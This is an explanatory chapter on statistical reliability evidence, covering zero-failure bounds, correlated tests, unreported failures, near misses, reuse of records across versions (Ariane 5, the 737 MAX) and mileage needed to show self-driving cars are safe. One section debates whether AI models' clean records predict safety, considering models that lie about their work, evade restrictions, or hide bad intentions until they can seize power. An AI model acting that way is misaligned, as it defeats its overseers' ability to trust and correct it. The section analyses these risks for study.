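Rare conditions are the hardest to represent in tests. A situation that arises once in 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of being absent from a log of 10,000 uses, so its estimated frequency may be a guess. Even if the estimate is right, a test that samples situations in proportion to their frequency will include few examples of it. Strigini and Littlewood say that code for handling hardware failures or corrupted data often gets few tests for this reason, since it rarely runs in normal operation. They suggest setting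 a stricter requirement for such functions and testing them more heavily. Hand-picked tests should not count toward the whole system's failure-free record, although a cautious tester may count the ones that fail.

An error in the profile also matters more for a stricter claim. An error that adds 1 in 100,000 to the failure rate hardly affects a claim of 1 in 1,000, but it makes the true rate at least ten times a claimed rate of 1 in a million.

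Testers can check a profile against logs of real use. If 3,000 logged uses all fall within the tested situations, the rule of three puts w, the share of real use outside those situations, below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The bound on failures in the tested situations can also be wrong up to 5% of the time, so the combined claim has at least 90% confidence. If the log contains untested situations, testers have to test them or add their share to the bound. Strigini and Littlewood know of no definitive measure of a profile's accuracy, but they consider even an informal comparison better than trusting the profile unchecked.

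Tests may miss a failure that appears only after a program has been running for a long time. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program with a counter that overflows, so that it works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. If testers run 10,000 fresh copies 1,000 times each, they will see 10 million runs without a failure and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 3.3 million. The true long-run rate is about 50 times higher. Another program they describe mishandles 29 February. If someone starts it on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failing, until 29 February 2020.

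Daniels and Tudor conclude that many software reliability models do not deserve confidence, because the chance of failure changes from run to run. Treating the date and the stored data as inputs, as Strigini and Littlewood recommend, would deal with failures that depend on them, provided that the tester tries long runs and unusual dates. Strigini and Littlewood also defend testing for the more modest purpose of showing that a system is not badly unreliable. For example, a timing fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch had more than a 1 in 100 chance of appearing on each mission, so 300 realistic trials would have had at least a 95% chance of revealing it.

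### Repeated trials of the same scenario

Suppose that testers send a delivery robot along 50 routes, 20 times each, and it never gets stuck. These 1,000 runs provide less evidence than runs on 1,000 different routes, because a robot that gets over a steep kerb once will probably get over it again. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Here m is the number of runs per scenario. The correlation measures how closely the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The formula comes from the variance of the number of failures. If runs are independent, the variance for m runs is m times the variance for one. Correlation adds a term for every pair of runs, which multiplies this variance by the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of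 independent runs.

With 20 runs per route and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 208 independent ones. The bound rises from 0.3% to 1.4%.

| Routes × runs per route | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 20 | 1,000 | 208 | 1 in 69 |
| 50 × 200 | 10,000 | 245 | 1 in 82 |
| 500 × 2 | 1,000 | 833 | 1 in 278 |
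| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 333 |

Repeating the same 50 routes can never give the equivalent of more than 250 independent runs (50 divided by the correlation of 0.2 between runs on the same route), so testing new routes adds much more evidence than repeating old ones.

Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a record with no failures, because every outcome is the same. They can estimate it from milder events, such as how often the robot hesitates on each route, or from an earlier version that failed more often. If they have no such data, they can assume a correlation of 1 and count each of the 50 routes as one trial, which gives a bound of 6%.

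Trials can also depend on one another even when they are not deliberate repeats. A failure may corrupt a program's memory and make the next failure more likely, or an aircraft may stay in rough weather for many minutes, so that successive trials take place in similar conditions. Reactor protection systems largely avoid this dependence because operators normally reset them after each shutdown, so the software starts every demand from the same state.

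An assessor who is unsure whether trials are independent can include that doubt in conservative Bayesian inference, as Salako and Zhao (2022) do in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They add a second unknown to the ordinary failure probability, the probability that a failure will be followed by another failure. If the two are equal, the trials are independent, and if the second is higher, failures and successes come in clusters. The assessor states how likely clustering is, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with that judgement.

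The doubt has little effect at first, but as clean trials accumulate, the assessor's confidence peaks and then falls toward zero. This happens because every outcome might repeat the one before. In that extreme case, a system that fails with probability 1 in 10,000 would have a 99.99% chance of a clean record of any length. A long clean record rules out most other explanations for an unreliable system's success, but not this one. In practice, outcomes could repeat because the tests were all easy or because the check for failures did not work.

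A small doubt about whether test runs are independent can greatly weaken a reliability claim. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example with 100,000 failure-free runs. An assessor who assumes the runs are independent can claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 21,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the runs are positively correlated, the claim weakens to below 1 in 10.

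The damage is smaller if the system may have no faults, since perfection would also account for an endless clean record. An assessor who is 70% sure of perfection and sees a 5% chance that trials are positively correlated can approach but not exceed 93% confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000. A few failures can also help, because they show that outcomes do not always repeat. Later clean runs can then raise confidence toward certainty, though it may take a great many. Assuming independence therefore does the least harm in a short test of a system with strong prior evidence, and the most when a long clean record is the main evidence. The model covers only dependence between one trial and the next, so it would not capture, for example, a seasonal pattern.

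### Failures that nobody records

If testers notice only a share s of failures, the recorded failure rate is s times the true one. A clean record of n trials puts the recorded rate below 3/n, so the bound on the true rate is

3 / (s × n)

After 3,000 trials with no recorded failures, the upper bound on the failure probability is 1 in 1,000 if testers notice every failure, 1 in 500 if they notice half and 1 in 100 if they notice a tenth. If nobody knows what share of failures testers notice, that share could be close to zero, and the record gives no bound.

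The detection rate must be for the kind of failure the claim covers. A pharmacy may learn of 95% of its mistakes because patients bring back tablets of the wrong color, but it may learn of very few cases where the tablets were the right color and ten times too strong. The 95% rate is therefore irrelevant to a claim about fatal overdoses.

Failures are easiest to detect when the right response is obvious. In a reactor protection test, every simulated incident should trigger a shutdown, so a computer can spot each failure. Failures are harder to detect when nobody knows a program's correct answer in advance, or when another model grades an AI system's answers.

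Littlewood (1996) notes in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* that companies are reluctant to release data on failures in operation for fear of harming their products' reputations. He suggests confidential reporting, which has worked for near-collisions between aircraft, or mandatory reporting of safety incidents. He adds that security breaches are by their nature incompletely observed. Under-reporting affects benchmarks too, since human drivers do not report all their crashes.

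Other failures come to light late. A fault that corrupts backups stays hidden until someone tries to restore one. If a company makes 3,000 backups and customers restore 60 of them without trouble, the exposure is 60, and the bound is 5% instead of 0.1%. If a defect in a hip implant can take two years to show, a cautious assessor leaves out the last two years of operations.

Testers can estimate s by planting failures. If reviewers catch all 30 planted failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% on their miss rate, and the bound from 3,000 clean trials rises only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 900. As with the planted errors for a pair of models, this works only if the planted failures are as hard to notice as real ones. Testers can also compare two separate reporting channels. If customer complaints reveal 30 failures and the company's monitoring recorded 20 of them, monitoring catches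 about two-thirds of failures. This estimate will be too high if the failures that customers complain about are also the easiest to monitor.

The corrections for dependent trials and unrecorded failures multiply, and the correction for untested situations is added. If the 1,000 robot runs have a design effect of 4.8, the testers notice half of all failures, and 1 in 1,000 real trips involves an untested situation, the bound is roughly 0.1% + 4.8 × 2 × 0.3%, or 3%, about ten times the uncorrected 0.3%.

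### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in failure. Near misses happen more often than failures, so their rate is easier to measure. The failure rate is the near-miss rate multiplied by the chance that a near miss turns into a failure.

Suppose that delivery robots make 100,000 trips without hitting anyone, but 12 times a robot stops within a few centimeters of a pedestrian. The absence of collisions bounds the collision rate at 1 in 33,000 trips. The 12 near misses bound the near-miss rate at 19.4 in 100,000 trips. If other evidence shows that at most 1 in 100 such encounters ends in a collision, the bound on the collision rate falls to about 1 in 510,000 trips.

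The improvement comes entirely from that other evidence. If the tester knows only that none of the 12 encounters ended in a collision, the chance that an encounter does so could be as high as 22%, and the bound is 1 in 23,000, slightly worse than the bound from the clean record alone. The method also covers only collisions that begin as the kind of encounter the testers recorded. A robot whose sensors miss a pedestrian completely may never brake, so it could hit someone without any earlier near misses.

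Near misses can change what an assessor should believe about a system's reliability. NASA treated flights with eroded O-rings as successes, although the erosion was evidence of a fault that could destroy a Shuttle.

Near misses can also be used to check reporting. If similar robots average 12 near misses in 100,000 trips, a city with the same underlying rate has only about a 1 in 160,000 chance of having none in the same number of trips. If a city reports none, either it is much safer for robots or its operators are not recording near misses, and an assessor should find out which before accepting its record of no collisions.

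## Carrying a record over to a new version or a wider use

Delivery robots rarely keep the same software for 100,000 trips. Operators fix bugs, add features and move into new cities, and after each change someone has to decide how many earlier failure-free trips still count. Strictly, none do, because the formulas assume that the same process produces the record and any future failures. But discarding 100,000 trips over a one-line fix seems absurd, so most assessors carry some of the record over. Two accidents show how dangerous this can be.

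### Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds after ignition, broke up and exploded. An inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that tells the flight computer how the rocket is moving. The designers had taken this unit and most of its software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

One routine in the software aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. It still ran for about 40 seconds of flight, because on Ariane 4 this let the launch team restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The programmers had protected some such conversions against overflow but not this one, because Ariane 4 could not come near the limit.

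Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after ignition, the number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The flight computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over.

Each Ariane 4 flight had tested the routine without failure, but only at Ariane 4's speeds. Every Ariane 5 flight would reach higher speeds that no Ariane 4 flight had, so the old record gives no bound on the routine's probability of failure on the new rocket. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) puts the probability that the first version of the control system would destroy the rocket at 100%. The inquiry board found that the unit's specification did not include Ariane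 5's trajectory. The project had also left the real unit out of its full simulations, partly because engineers considered it already qualified. One ground test with the new trajectory would have exposed the fault.

### The 737 MAX

Unlike the Ariane 5 software, which stayed the same while its surroundings changed, the Boeing 737 MAX had a changed design. It did the same job as earlier 737s, which had carried passengers for almost 50 years, but its larger engines, mounted further forward, altered how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with a new control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

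The first crash was Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people, according to the 2019 report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as a major failure condition rather than a catastrophic one, which made the permitted probability 10,000 times higher. The classification assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and counter it within seconds. According to the Indonesian investigators, it did not account for repeated activations or for the other warnings that the same faulty sensor would set off.

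The 737's long record included no hours with MCAS. The Lion Air aircraft had a near miss on the flight before it crashed. The same fault appeared, and the crew cut the power to the tail's motor and landed safely. Their report to the engineers mentioned neither that step nor the stall warning that had sounded throughout the flight. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the MAX as an example of how badly wrong a safety assessment made before operation can be.

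### "Proven in use"

Manufacturers often want to reuse software that has run for years elsewhere, and IEC 61508 allows them to offer its operating history as evidence. Engineers call such software "proven in use". According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the standard accepts this history only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use.

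Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, complain that many developers just "put in the numbers". They imagine a company that wants to run safety-critical software on an operating system with logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. The company needs to show fewer than one failure in 10 million hours. That takes 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, so the logs seem more than sufficient.

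An operating system keeps internal state, so what it does at any moment can depend on everything that has happened since it was switched on. A single trial is therefore a whole session from start-up to shutdown, and its input is the full sequence of events with their timing. Hardly any such sequence will ever happen twice. Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how anyone could show that sessions in the new use will follow the same distribution as the old ones. They also tighten the three conditions that apply to any test record. The mix of inputs in the new use must be identical to the mix in the old one, and the record must include every failure, even those that another fault concealed. To keep the trials independent, the software must start each one in a known state, or the assessor must identify and exclude every exception. They further require that no unnoticed feature of the surroundings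 affects the software.

They mean "identical" literally. Some programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. The old users' logs contain no such periods, and the new user may not know that the mode exists. If equipment at the new site occasionally produces the combination, the program will fail each time, even though the old and new mixes of inputs differ in only that one case. An assessor who knew how often the combination would occur could add its frequency to the bound, as for any untested situation.

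An example of the last condition comes from a moderately critical program whose developers had assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Years of failure-free operation could not have revealed this dependence unless the signal had been lost during that time.

Some systems can satisfy the conditions, such as reactor protection systems that start every demand from the same state.

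### What a repair does to the count

Suppose a program has failed once in 10,000 hours, and its programmers have fixed the fault. It has since run another 1,000 hours without failing. There are several ways to count this record.

| Method | 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Keep the first 10,000 hours and the failure | 1 in 2,100 hours |
| Keep the first 10,000 hours but drop the failure | 1 in 3,300 hours |
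| Count only the hours since the fix | 1 in 330 hours |

Dropping a repaired failure from the record is wrong even if the fix worked perfectly. Programmers can fix the cause of every failure they see, so a tester who deleted repaired failures would always have a clean record, however often the program failed. If a program contains hundreds of rare faults, removing the one that happened to show up hardly changes its failure rate.

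Keeping both the old version's hours and its failure in the record is reasonable if the fix made nothing worse. That condition needs a separate argument, because the old hours contain no evidence about code that did not yet exist. Counting only the new version's hours avoids the need for that argument but discards most of the evidence.

Engineers in other fields avoid this problem by changing little at a time. They redesign the part that has proved weakest, show with ordinary tests that the new part is better, and conclude that the whole machine has improved. Littlewood and Strigini accept that many such steps, with enough time in service after each, could turn an ordinary product into an extremely reliable one. But even in a mechanical structure, strengthening one part can shift the strain to another that was not designed to bear it. They think the argument is convincing only if designers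 keep the interactions between parts simple, for example by running separate functions on separate computers.

Repairs to machine-learned systems are harder to trust because retraining a network to fix one kind of error may change its behavior elsewhere. Bishop and colleagues warn that such repairs could make the failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

### Giving partial credit

Salako and colleagues call the rule that only records from identical systems count as evidence "too Draconian". Small changes can ruin a system's reliability, but they rarely do, so an old record remains relevant, though weaker, evidence. They propose that the assessor state a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. For a bug fix, the assessor could estimate this probability from how often fixes have made similar systems less reliable.

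The argument is strongest when a designer adds an independent monitor that can only trigger the safe action, such as shutting down a reactor. The new system can then fail dangerously only on demands where the old one would also have failed. MCAS was different because it could cause a dangerous movement that would not have occurred on earlier 737s.

How much the old record is worth depends mainly on the remaining doubt about the change. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an old system that fails with known probability p per demand and an assessor who is sure with probability c that its replacement is no worse. In the worst case, the replacement matches the old system with probability c and otherwise fails every time, so its expected probability of failure is

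c × p + (1 − c)

If the old system fails once in 100,000 demands and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the worst-case probability that the new version fails on a given demand is about 1 in 100. The figure would be practically the same if the old system were 1,000 times better.

The doubt has less effect on the estimate if the assessor can limit how bad the new version could be. In slides for a workshop, Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who has a 10% doubt about a claim of one mishap in 10 million missions. If the true figure could be 1 in 100 when the claim is wrong, the assessor should put the chance of a mishap at about 1 in 1,000 per mission. He suggests looking for a "backup claim" that would hold even if the main argument failed. With a backup claim of 1 in 10,000, the same doubt gives about 1 in 100,000.

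Littlewood and colleagues also found that assessors who are certain the new version is no worse can be too optimistic if they use their beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one. Suppose there was a 90% chance that the old system failed once in 10,000 demands and a 10% chance that it failed half the time. A replacement that failed half the time would almost certainly fail at least one of 100 tests, so a clean result would leave an expected failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. But suppose the programmers had improved the bad system until it failed only once in 100 demands. Its remaining faults would be harder to find, so it would pass 100 tests 37% of the time, and the expected failure probability after a clean result would be about 1 in 2,000.

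The same method applies when a system stays the same but its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% sure that the car will be at least as safe in summer. Under their assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less.

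In an example from Salako and colleagues, a car moves to a new city. The assessor wants 95% confidence that it causes less than one death per 100 million miles, and starts out 90% sure that it is 100 times safer than that in each city. Without a record from elsewhere, the car needs 75.5 million clean miles. If the assessor is also 95% sure that the new city is no harder, their formula gives these requirements:

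| Clean miles in the old city | Clean miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The longer record is less useful because the assessor has not said how a car that is nearly perfect in the old city would do in the new one. The worst prior assigns the 5% doubt about the new city to that case, and 10 billion clean miles make the case much more probable. The assessor could avoid this by justifying the belief that a car that does extremely well in one city will not do badly in the other. An assessor who is only 80% sure that the new city is no harder gets no help from the old miles.

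### Growing in stages

An operator can also widen a system's use gradually, with each failure-free stage justifying the next. For an assessor with no prior opinion, the chance that the next stage is failure-free is t0/(t0 + t), where t0 is the failure-free use so far and t is the length of the next stage. For that chance to be at least 95%, the next stage can be no longer than a nineteenth of all previous use.

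| Next stage compared with all use so far | Chance that it is clean |
|---|---|
| 1/99 | 99% |
| 1/19 | 95% |
| 1/9 | 90% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 9% |

After 100,000 clean robot trips, the next stage could be about 5,300 trips. Reaching a total of a million trips would take 45 stages sized by the same rule, and the chance that all of them are clean is only 10%, the same as for a single large stage. Working in stages lets the operator stop at the first failure. If the remaining 900,000 trips all took place before anyone could react, this assessor would expect nine failures on average.

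Use can grow much faster if the operator has good reasons to trust the system beforehand. In their paper on bootstrapping, Bishop and colleagues start from the probability that a system has no dangerous design faults and assume the worst about everything else. They calculate the "confidence horizon", the amount of further use for which the chance of a mishap stays below an agreed limit. The horizon is a multiple of the use so far without a mishap, and the multiple depends on the initial probability.

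| Next stage compared with all use so far | Initial belief needed for a 95% chance of a clean stage | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/25 | 7% | 53% |
| 1/5 | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as large | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as large | 95% | 99% |

For a stage 100 times as large as all earlier use, nearly all of the confidence has to come from the initial belief, but the record contributes much more when the stage is small.

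A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner than a fixed one. Suppose the initial belief is 92%, so the horizon is five times the clean use so far. After one clean year, a fixed fleet can run for five more. If vehicles instead join at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time. It reaches six times its present level when total time has grown by a factor of √6, or about 2.45, so the horizon is only about 1.45 years.

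In one of their examples, five vehicles at a restricted site such as a mine complete a two-year pilot, or 120 vehicle-months, without a mishap. This record supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation, which would take the same five vehicles ten years. If the operator adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses up the 600 vehicle-months in ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year makes them last more than 15 months.

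For a short trial, a strong belief that a car's accident rate is very low has nearly the same effect as a belief that the car has no faults, which Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to hold about a car for public roads. Their example is an assessor who is 80% sure that the rate is below one in 100 million kilometers and accepts a 10% risk of an accident during the trial. Each stage can then be three times as large as all earlier use. With vehicles that drive 10,000 kilometers a month, the operator can run one in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Even if the accident rate were exactly at the assumed limit, the first 100 vehicle-months would add only about one percentage point to the risk.

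Under their method, a single mishap removes all confidence. They consider this reasonable early on, because a car that meets a target of one serious accident in 100 million kilometers would have only a 0.1% chance of an accident in its first 100,000. Later, even a good fleet will have accidents, so the method no longer fits. It also assumes that the vehicles and their use stay the same between stages. Companies such as Waymo, the driverless taxi operator, keep updating their software, so their stages also depend on an argument that each version is no worse than the last.

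### Do the records of AI models carry over?

AI developers also describe their releases as a staged process. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that the company deploys less powerful versions first to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, to arrive at a single moment. It now expects a continuous series of more useful systems, so it argues that the way to "make the next system safe and beneficial is to learn from the current system".

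Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Until an AI is able to kill everyone, they write, developers can notice and correct their mistakes, but after that, the method used to give the AI acceptable goals has to work on the first try. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch. They also think that developers have no theory that could predict whether a method that worked before that point will work after it, because AI systems are grown by training instead of designed piece by piece.

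In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, agrees that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but says they can learn something about it from earlier experiments and failures.

Counting uses does not settle the disagreement, because only some uses test for a given failure. For example, only backups that someone has tried to restore count as exposure to the risk of a corrupted backup. Similarly, only occasions when a model could have seized power count as exposure to the risk that it would. If no model has had such an opportunity, that exposure is zero, even after billions of answered queries. Advocates of iterative deployment therefore have to rely on lesser failures, such as models lying about their work or getting around restrictions, and treat them as near misses with the same causes as the disaster they want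 to avoid.

To support this, they would need evidence that the causes are the same. For example, training that makes a model lie less should also make it less likely to misuse wider access, and this should still hold for the next, more capable model. Before releasing each new model, they could also predict its failure rates from those of earlier models, then publish how accurate the predictions were. By the success-run formula, ten correct predictions in a row would give an 11 in 12 chance that the next is correct. This assumes that the next step is like the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

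The critics would need evidence that a model's behavior depends on what it could get away with. Researchers could give models chances to gain something by breaking a rule, raise the odds of success each time, and see whether violations become much more common. If they did, that would show that good behavior in a weak position is a poor guide to behavior in a strong one. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that intended to wait for a real opportunity might behave well in all the tests.

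A clean record favors one explanation over another only if the record is less likely under the second. Suppose each generation of models with bad intentions had a 50% chance of giving itself away through a clumsy attempt. Five clean generations would then reduce the odds of bad intentions by a factor of 32. If such models never gave themselves away, the odds would not change. Advocates of iterative deployment therefore need evidence that weaker models are bad at hiding their intentions, while critics need evidence that models can hide bad intentions before they can act on them.

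## How many miles a self-driving car would need

Every mile a self-driving car drives is a chance of a fatal crash, so those chances can be counted, whereas nobody knows how many chances AI models have had to seize power. Governments also count deaths on ordinary roads, so there is a known death rate to compare self-driving cars with. In a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock used that rate to calculate how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety.

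"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, that record puts the upper bound on their death rate at 230 per 100 million miles, about 200 times the human rate. The test cars also usually had trained operators on board who could take over.

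### RAND's three calculations

Kalra and Paddock began with the number of miles without a death that would show a rate no higher than the human one:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − H)

By the exact zero-failure bound, a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate per mile is no higher than that of human drivers. A car 20% safer than human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over that distance and have only a 9% chance of driving it without one.

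They then asked how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20%. If a fleet has x deaths, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √x deaths either side of x, which is 1.96/√x as a share of x. Setting that share to 0.2 gives

x = (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths

At the human death rate, cars would drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 deaths occurred. A regulator doesn't need to know this much to approve a car. The required mileage also rises as the car gets safer, to 88 billion miles for a car with a tenth of the human death rate.

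Their last calculation comes closest to the question that a regulator would ask, which is whether the car is safer than people:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The car's true death rate is λ. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a car that is no safer than human drivers to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning a car with death rate λ has an 80% chance of passing. A car 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842 it would need 5 billion, but it would have only a 50% chance of passing.

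Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for reported injuries and crashes. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
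| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The time needed to drive the required miles depends on the size of the fleet. A hundred cars, more than any known fleet had in 2016, would cover 22 million miles a year on that schedule. Ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days, but 11 billion would take them five years. Fleets have grown since 2016. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison that covered 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo cars with no human driver.

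### Why small improvements take so many miles

If A is the car's improvement over human drivers, as a fraction, then λ is (1 − A) × H and the last formula becomes

n = 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A² × H)

As A, the car's improvement over human drivers, approaches zero, the number of miles needed to show it grows without limit. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths and a car 20% safer about 9. The car's count would typically vary by about 3 either way, so chance could easily hide the difference. Over 100 billion miles, the expected counts are 1,090 and 872, and the typical variation is only about 30. The gap grows in proportion to the miles, while the random variation grows only with their square root.

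Halving the size of a small improvement therefore roughly quadruples the miles needed to show it. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the 100 cars. Showing a 1% improvement takes about 5.6 trillion miles, more than all Americans drive in a year and a half. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing the test, however far it drives.

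### Where the approximation breaks down

For a car 80% safer than human drivers, the same formula gives 177 million miles, and for a perfect car it gives zero. Both figures are too low, because even a car that causes no deaths needs 275 million miles. Over 177 million miles, human drivers would cause 1.9 deaths on average and have a 14% chance of causing none, so a record with no deaths over that distance would not reach 95% confidence.

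The error comes from replacing the distribution of death counts with a bell curve, which fits poorly when the expected count is small. Kalra and Paddock limit this approximation to cases with more than 30 expected failures. But they apply the formula for showing an improvement to cars up to 90% safer than human drivers, and the expected number of deaths in that formula falls below 30 once the car is more than about 31% safer.

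The Poisson distribution avoids the problem because it gives the exact probability of each possible count. For a car 80% safer than human drivers, the test has to allow up to two deaths in 578 million miles. Human drivers would have a 5% chance of causing two or fewer deaths over that distance, and the safer car would pass 87% of the time. A test that allowed only one death would need 435 million miles, but the car would pass only 75% of the time, short of the required 80%.

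| Car's improvement over human drivers | Miles by RAND's formula | Miles by exact calculation | Deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 billion | 54 billion | about 550 |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 12.9 billion | about 120 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 |

The correction is small for cars slightly safer than human drivers but large for cars that are much safer. It strengthens Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that a fleet of 100 cars could not practically show any improvement in the death rate between 5% and 90%. With the exact figures, even a fleet of cars that are 90% safer would need 20 years instead of three.

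### Which human drivers?

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimated in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that the death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, which lowers the miles needed from 275 million to 272 million. The rate had risen from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, when 217 million miles without a death would have been enough. The benchmark could therefore have changed considerably during a test that took 12.5 years.

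Estimates of the death rate for the first half of 2026 differ. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that NHTSA put it at 1.02, which would require 294 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12, or 267 million miles. The rate also tends to be lower in the first half of the year than in the second, so the full-year figure is the better benchmark.

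Kalra and Paddock treated the human fatality rate as known exactly, and they warn that allowing for uncertainty in it would require even more miles. Random variation adds little uncertainty, since a count of 36,640 deaths in a year is accurate to about 1%. The choice of drivers and roads matters much more. In 2025 the rate ranged from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so the miles needed without a death would range from 637 million to 188 million. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate, so leaving them out would lower the benchmark and raise the mileage needed.

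The formulas also assume a constant rate and independent miles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that software updates and changing surroundings may break both assumptions. Zhao and colleagues think a constant rate can still be a reasonable first approximation if a simple safety system keeps the overall accident rate low and steady while the rest of the software changes.

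A fatal crash could force a redesign that makes the earlier data obsolete, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths involving the same version of the car, and no company or regulator would leave the software unchanged for that long.

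### Counting crashes instead of deaths

A test could need fewer miles if it counted crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are more common. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that crashes may be the more important measure. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. Using RAND's graph, he put the distance needed to show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers at about one million miles. A hundred cars could cover that in a year at 10,000 miles each.

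His figure assumes no crashes, and it falls between two benchmarks that differ because many drivers never report their crashes. Kalra and Paddock give a reported rate of 190 crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated true rate of 382. Demonstrating these rates would take 1.6 million and 780,000 crash-free miles, respectively. Google's cars had been in 11 crashes over 1.3 million miles, four of them severe enough to require a report to the authorities. Those four amount to about 310 crashes per 100 million miles, which is well above the reported rate for human drivers and below the estimated true rate.

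Using crash rates to estimate death rates also requires knowing how often crashes are fatal. US roads had one death for every 174 reported crashes in 2013. If a self-driving car crashes half as often as human drivers and its crashes are no deadlier, its death rate is at most half theirs. But showing that its crashes are no deadlier takes separate evidence. By the rule of three, 522 crashes without a death would show that fewer than one in 174 is fatal, and the car would need to drive about 550 million miles to have that many crashes. That is twice the distance needed to bound the death rate directly. As with near misses, crash data can reduce the miles needed only when combined with other evidence. In this case, that evidence is the protection that seat belts and airbags give, which does not extend to pedestrians.

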